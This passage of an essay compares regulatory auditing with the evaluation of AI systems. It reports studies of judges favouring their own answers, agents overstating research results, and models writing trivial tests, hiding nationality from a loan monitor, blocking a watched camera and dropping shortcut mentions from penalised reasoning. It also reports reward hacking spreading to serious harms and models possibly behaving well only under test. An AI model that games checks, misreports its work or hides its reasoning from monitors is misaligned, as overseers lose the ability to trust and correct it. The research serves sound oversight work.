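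The judges also received different help. In Lin's study, the rubric included the official answer wherever the examiners had published one, while the judges on IFEval received a criterion but no model answer. Lin regraded twelve of the questions to see which part of the rubric mattered. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference to how well the judges agreed. Also removing the official answer lowered agreement from 0.89 to 0.63, on a scale where 1 means that the judges are interchangeable, and raised scores by 7 percentage points.

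An official answer might therefore suppress self-preference where a list of criteria does not. This is a guess, because Lin did not report self-preference separately for the grading without official answers. Official answers also offer little help with tasks where nobody knows the right answer, including much of the work that developers would most like models to judge.

A newer medical study supports Pombal and colleagues' finding. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges ranked the same answer, and removing the rubric did not weaken the effect. The bias also does not seem to depend on judges knowing who wrote each answer, since revealing the models' identities reduced it by only about 8%. However, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that in other settings, labelling an answer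 as the judge's own or as another's can bias judges in both directions.

All of this is evidence of bias in graders. Pombal and colleagues tested existing models and did not train any, so it doesn't show that a model has learned to inflate its marks because doing so is rewarded. A judge may score its own style highly, or make the same mistake when checking an answer as when writing it. But if a developer rewards a model according to its own verdicts, training will strengthen whatever the model wrongly passes. Pombal and colleagues expect this to make models game their rewards sooner, though they have not tested it.

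They also found that rubrics worked much better than asking a judge to choose between its own answer and a rival's. A developer's choice of judge resembles a Gujarat factory's choice of auditor, because it can raise a score without changing the model.

### Models' reports on their own work

An AI agent that spends days on a research project usually writes up the results. If overseers rely on the write-up, they judge the agent by evidence it supplied.

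*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Models had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, without having seen it. The models ran experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but the best attempt achieved only 15% of the human technique's gain. The models' write-ups overstated these results.

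Epoch AI could compare the techniques' measured gains, so the overstatement in the write-ups did not mislead it. An overseer with only the write-ups would have thought the models were better at research than they were.

It is unclear why the models overstated their results. Training may have rewarded confident reports, in which case overstatement would be a learned way of managing the evidence. The models may also be poor judges of research. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) summarises an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues in which agents had six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The original researchers gave the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents failed partly because they misjudged what was good enough to publish. An agent that cannot tell good research from bad will overrate its own even if it has nothing to gain.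 To separate the two explanations, researchers could check whether a model overrates its own work more than similar work by others, and whether training on human approval widens the gap.

Developers also use models to measure how much work models do. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company compiled about 15,000 tasks from internal records. Claude examined how people and AI had done them, and a separate Claude model rated each kind of task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but none of it reached full autonomy.

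This arrangement gives Claude an opportunity to influence the figure, but there is no evidence so far that it did. Errors of judgement could still distort the figure, because it may be hard to tell whether Claude led a task or only collaborated on it. If the judge rated one in ten collaborative tasks a level too high, the true share of work led by Claude would be about 19% instead of 26%. The judge could equally have been too strict, in which case the true share would be higher than 26%.

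The February estimate limits how lenient the judge can have been. If much of the work was already collaborative in February, a judge that promoted one task in ten would have reported far more than 1%. So a constant bias probably does not explain the increase, if Anthropic rated both months the same way.

The 26% figure is meant to help the public and governments see how quickly AI is taking over its own development. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data so that they can monitor such figures. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published an outside assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing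 about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. This agrees with Anthropic's claim that Claude does a substantial part of the work, but it does not verify the 26% because METR estimated the speed of research, not who leads it.

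## Which lessons from regulation carry over to evaluating AI systems?

Regulators do better when companies cannot easily influence the rules, when someone independent takes the measurements, and when breaking a rule is likely to cost more than following it. Researchers have tried a version of each on AI systems. The results are only partly encouraging, because an approach that works on a company's managers may work differently on a system whose behaviour comes from training.

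### Sealing the goal in an envelope

A statute protects a rule because a company has to win over a legislature to change it. For a system that learns its goal while it acts, Armstrong and colleagues propose a protection that would, in theory, make influence impossible. They explain it with an envelope that contains the system's goal:

- If the system must pursue the goal that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it cannot influence the goal, because it cannot change the past.
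- If it must pursue whatever goal the envelope contains an hour from now, it can write in an easy one.
- If it must pursue the goal that the envelope would have contained an hour from now had nobody switched the system on, it again has no influence. It can still write in the envelope, but its own message tells it nothing about what would otherwise have been there.

The last instruction is an example of the *counterfactual method*. To apply it to any learning process, designers choose a default strategy π. For each possible world μ, they work out what would have happened if the system had followed π, and which goal the original process would have learned from that:

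P(goal R | world μ) = sum over all histories h of P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h).

The system's real actions do not appear in the formula, so they cannot change which goal is right in the world it is in, though they can help it find out which world that is. The second agent in the grid experiment used this method, with walking to the mother as the default strategy, so it gained nothing by asking the father or asking nobody.

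Somebody still has to choose the default. If the default had been to walk to the father, his answer would have been the right one, and the formula would work just as well. Designers also have to define in advance what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. On a grid of twelve squares, a program can calculate what would have happened without the system's interference, but it could only guess what a chatbot's users would want today if they had never talked to the chatbot.

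Fixing the rules in advance is a much easier lesson to apply to AI systems. A developer can write the grading criteria before training and give the system no way to edit them. But the criteria may still depend on something the system produces.

### Rewarding a step before anyone sees where it leads

*MONA*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, describes a task in which a language model writes part of the criterion it is scored on. The model read a description of a programming problem, wrote test cases for it, and then wrote a program. The model's score depended on how many of those tests the program passed. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem.

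Suppose a model writes tests and then a program, and is rewarded for the correctness of the tests and for the share of them the program passes. Thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9 for correctness, but the program passes only 60% of the thorough tests and 100% of the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with all the reward that follows it, so the model learns to write trivial tests, which earn 0.9 + 1 = 1.9, instead of thorough ones, which earn 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5.

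MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes this incentive by changing what a step gets credit for:

ordinary credit = reward now + expected later rewards

MONA credit = reward now + the overseer's approval.

The approval is the overseer's advance estimate of how useful the step will be later. In the example, both kinds of test now earn 0.9, so the model gains nothing by writing easier tests for itself. If the overseer also prefers thorough tests, the model has a reason to write them.

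Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks, using the same rewards for both.

| Task | Shortcut | After ordinary training | After MONA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write tests, then a program that passes them | Write trivial tests | High scores on its own tests, but bad programs | Lower scores on its own tests, but better programs |
| Remove the nationality from a loan application, then decide on it | Hint at the nationality in the wording | Used nationality without alerting a monitor | Did not use nationality |
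| Push one box into a hole that a camera watches | Block the camera and push in two boxes | Blocked the camera | Pushed in one box |

The researchers judged the programs with better tests that they had withheld. The task was somewhat artificial because, to leave room for improvement, they had told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions.

The loan task shows how subtle a shortcut can be. The researchers invented loan applications in which the applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model had to rewrite each application and then decide from the rewritten text alone. After ordinary training, it described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with concern, then rejected the English teacher's application. The monitor checked for mentions of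 nationality and found almost none.

MONA stops working if the overseer waits for results. In another version of the loan task, a second model that was not being trained made the decision from the rewritten text, and the outcome served as the approval. The model in training learned to convey nationality through its tone, and the second model detected it. Better forecasters might not help. Farquhar and colleagues point out that traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden hint and correctly predict a high reward, leading the overseer to approve the step without understanding why.

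### What MONA costs

MONA does not prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming task, for example, the model can still write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. It can also gain by persuading the overseer that a bad step is good. Farquhar and colleagues prove only that the model has no incentive to set up later rewards. Overseers therefore have to keep steps small enough to judge accurately.

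A system that earns credit only for steps its overseer understands will also miss good ideas that the overseer doesn't. In a match against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. No overseer would have approved it in advance. Rejecting it would have had no benefit, because the rules of Go define winning exactly. Where the score is unreliable, a strange move that scores well may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the scoring, and it can be worth giving up the brilliant moves to avoid the exploits.

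The loss in performance from using MONA also depends on the quality of the approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original project's data that the system cheated 91.5% of the time on the camera task after ordinary training. With MONA and perfect approval, it never cheated and did what its designers intended 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with predictions from small trained models. The best version still never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. This may be weak evidence about imperfect approval, because Heath trained that version for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original.

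In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to use closer monitoring rather than MONA for the time being, because models were still too weak to do much harm. In the nearly two years since, OpenAI's agents have broken into other companies.

### Can a model write its own rubric?

In Gujarat, auditors reported more honestly once factories no longer chose and paid them. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses no separate auditor for most of the work. The paper trains a small model, Qwen3-4B, to split a task into parts and hand each part to a copy of itself. Before a copy starts work, the model writes a rubric with weighted criteria for that part. Another copy then grades the result.

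The model could write easy rubrics and give itself full marks. To guard against this, Lyu and colleagues do not let the model change a rubric after seeing the work. They also reward it for a rubric only if the rubric ranks successful attempts above failed ones, regardless of how high the marks are.

To find out which attempts succeeded, the researchers copied the state of the game at the moment the model handed over a part, and had the model try that part several times. An outside check then labelled each attempt a success or a failure. For each pair of a success and a failure, the penalty on the rubric is

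max(0, δ − score of the success + score of the failure),

where δ is the margin by which the success should win. If δ is 0.2 and the rubric gives the success 0.7 and the failure 0.6, the penalty is 0.1. If it gives the success 0.6 and the failure 0.7, the penalty is 0.3. Adding 0.2 to both scores changes nothing, so the model cannot reduce the penalty by being generous to everyone.

Lyu and colleagues used two text games. In the crafting game, a program can check every part of a task. In the coordination game, the program can check only the final result, so an outside language model labelled the parts.

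| How the parts were scored during training | Tasks completed, crafting | Tasks completed, coordination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass or fail, by the outside check | 68.93% | 51.93% |
| The model's own rubrics, with no training in writing them | 72.26% | 51.10% |
| The model's own rubrics, trained against the outside check | 74.84% | 60.26% |
| The same, with an extra reward for spreading out the scores | 65.77% | Not reported |

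Training the rubrics raised success in the crafting game modestly, from 72.26% to 74.84%, across three training runs whose results varied by more than a point. Using rubrics and grades from a much larger outside model gave a similar result, 73.10%. This suggests that a model can learn to write criteria that are useful for its own training when a program can check outcomes.

The gain in the coordination game was larger, about nine points, although no program could check the parts. The outside model judged them instead, and a program still checked the final result. If the outside model had consistently approved careless work, the rubrics would probably have come to approve it too. So the experiment does not show that self-evaluation works when nobody can check anything, as with much research and advice. Lyu and colleagues leave tasks without a checkable final result to future work.

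The bottom row of the table suggests how easily self-evaluation can go wrong. A rubric that gives successes 0.9 and failures 0.1 spreads the scores as widely as one that reverses those scores. Rewarding the spread therefore reinforces confident grading whether or not it is correct, and success fell by nine points even though the model was also learning from verified outcomes.

The most useful result for overseers may be that training with the model's own rubrics in the coordination game needed about 44,000 verdicts from the outside model, compared with 148,000 when the outside model judged every part. An overseer with a limited budget could use the savings to check the grader, much as engineers in Gujarat repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings.

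Lyu and colleagues train on outcomes and Farquhar and colleagues warn against letting approval depend on them, but both can be right because the outcomes differ. In the crafting game, the model could not affect the program that checked its work, and the program measured what the researchers wanted. In MONA's programming task, the model wrote the tests itself, and in the loan task, the score rewarded using nationality, which the model was supposed to ignore. Before training on an outcome, an overseer should ask whether the system can affect the measurement and whether it could score well by doing something the overseer would forbid.

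### Penalties that fall on the evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it for signs of cheating. *CoT Monitoring*, from OpenAI, reported that a monitor given this reasoning detected cheating on programming tasks much better than one given only the model's actions and outputs. Overseers may be tempted to also penalise the model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut.

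*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures are from a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

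Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, 112 of them silently. If the total rose by 26%, it took 1,260 at the end, about 459 of them silently. The number of silent shortcuts would have quadrupled, but an overseer who counted suspicious words would have seen a great improvement.

This was a small run that Google did not use for any product, but Google could compare it with a similar run in which the penalty was calculated without the reasoning. In that second run, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is probably why the model stopped mentioning them in the first.

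Penalising an AI system for what its reasoning reveals is like fining a factory for every violation in its own logbook. The owner could stop the violations, but it is easier to stop recording them. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. In their example, a system trained against a scanner for malicious code may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Google's response is to leave the reasoning unpenalised, which preserves it as evidence. The overseer must then discourage the behaviour it reveals in another way, such as by correcting the reward that encouraged the shortcut.

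A model's reasoning may be hard to monitor even when training doesn't penalise it. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models with rewards that contradicted their instructions but did not penalise their reasoning. The rewards favoured answers above the word limit, responses by Google's Gemini models over equally good ones by Anthropic's Claude, and programs that failed some of their tests. The models learned to cheat, but a monitor reading their reasoning flagged only 18% of the cases. For example, a model might reason carefully about staying within the word limit and then write three times as much.

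Yan and Hewitt think this happens because models reason about what the prompt asks for, while training rewards something else. To fix this, they have a language model look at which answers earned high rewards, guess what the reward favours, and add that guess to the prompt during training. This raised two measures of the monitor's performance by 24 and 42 percentage points. The models still cheated, but they now stated it in their reasoning, in one case writing "We need to produce buggy solution".

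MONA's loan task also suggests that a model can hide information even when it isn't penalized for being open. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality. It still hinted at nationality instead of stating it, probably because earlier training had made it less likely to discuss the subject openly.

### Training changes the system itself

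The threat of fines in Taiwan changed what was profitable for Meta in one country, but it didn't change the company's interest in advertising revenue. Training an AI system changes its tendencies, and these can persist when nobody is checking. A well-designed penalty in training could therefore achieve more than a fine.

A badly designed reward can do more damage for the same reason. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained a model to cheat on tasks where cheating did minor harm. Its rate of successful cheating on tasks where cheating did serious harm then rose from 28% to 78%. Training it only on tasks without oversight also raised its rate of successful cheating on tasks where it had to evade oversight, from 23% to 50%. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, which makes such spread more likely. But Golechha, Black and Bloom, in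 *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, cite a 2025 Anthropic study in which models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated ways.

A bad emissions test leads to dirty cars, but it doesn't usually make carmakers more likely to commit tax fraud. AI developers have to consider such side effects, because training a system on a flawed test might teach it unwanted behavior beyond what the test measures. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help developers find the flawed tests that do the most damage.

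Fines still work on AI developers, who have revenue to lose and can retrain a model or hold it back. Failing a test after training does not change the model unless the developer acts on the result.

### Copies share their mistakes

An overseer who hires several auditors can expect them to make different mistakes. If three auditors each have an independent 20% chance of missing a flaw, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time. But three copies of one AI model may all miss the same flaws, which would leave the chance at 20%. Assigning graders at random does not help if they are all copies of that model. If another copy did the work being graded, the graders may also share the misunderstanding that caused the flaw.

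Company staff also share assumptions, and human auditors learn from the same textbooks, so copies of a model differ from them only in degree. Lyu and colleagues' results show that copies can still be useful graders if they have been trained with an outside check to tell success from failure. That check has to catch the mistakes the copies share, so it should be a program, a person or at least a different model.

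### Does a more capable system find shaping cheaper?

A company with better lobbyists can change a rule for less money. Similarly, a more capable model may be better at finding flaws in a test, persuading its graders or hiding what it did. In the experiments on minor and serious harm, the tendency to cheat spread more in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

But capability also makes honest work easier. Suppose a weak model earns full marks 30% of the time by working honestly and 50% of the time by cheating, while a stronger one earns them 95% of the time honestly and 99% of the time by cheating. Although the stronger model is much better at cheating, the advantage of cheating has fallen from 20 percentage points to 4, so training favors cheating less strongly. The advantage would grow again on tasks too hard for the stronger model to do honestly.

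Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This evidence does not suggest that cheating simply increases with capability. Developers may have got better at training models not to cheat. The models might also recognise tests and behave well only during them, and Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on that possibility.

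### What evaluators can do that regulators cannot

Evaluators of AI systems can often test whether a suspected influence changed a decision, whereas nobody can rerun history without the lobbyists to see whether a rule would still have changed. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave the models the same applications again, changing only the nationality. The performance of the model with ordinary training collapsed, while the MONA model's performance stayed the same. The collapse showed that nationality had affected the ordinary model's decisions, although the monitor had found nothing.

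Evaluators can also return a system to an earlier state and let it try again, as Lyu and colleagues did to train their rubrics. They can repeat the training, too. Yan and Hewitt trained each model once with the flawed reward and once with a correct one, so they could attribute the difference in behaviour to the reward. A comparable experiment on pollution audits required hundreds of factories, two years and a cooperative regulator.

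A developer can rerun, reset and retrain its model at will, while an outside evaluator can do only what the developer allows. A written right of access would therefore help an AI evaluator more than a factory inspector, because an inspector can't reset a factory even with full access.

Rerunning a test also reveals only the influences that an evaluator thinks to vary. Farquhar and colleagues knew to change the nationality because they had built the task around it. With a real loan model, an evaluator might change the applicant's nationality, age and postcode, find no effect, and miss a bias that depends on the applicant's employer. Once a system has acted outside the test, resetting it does not undo its effects on other people's computers or on the opinions of the people who will grade it next.
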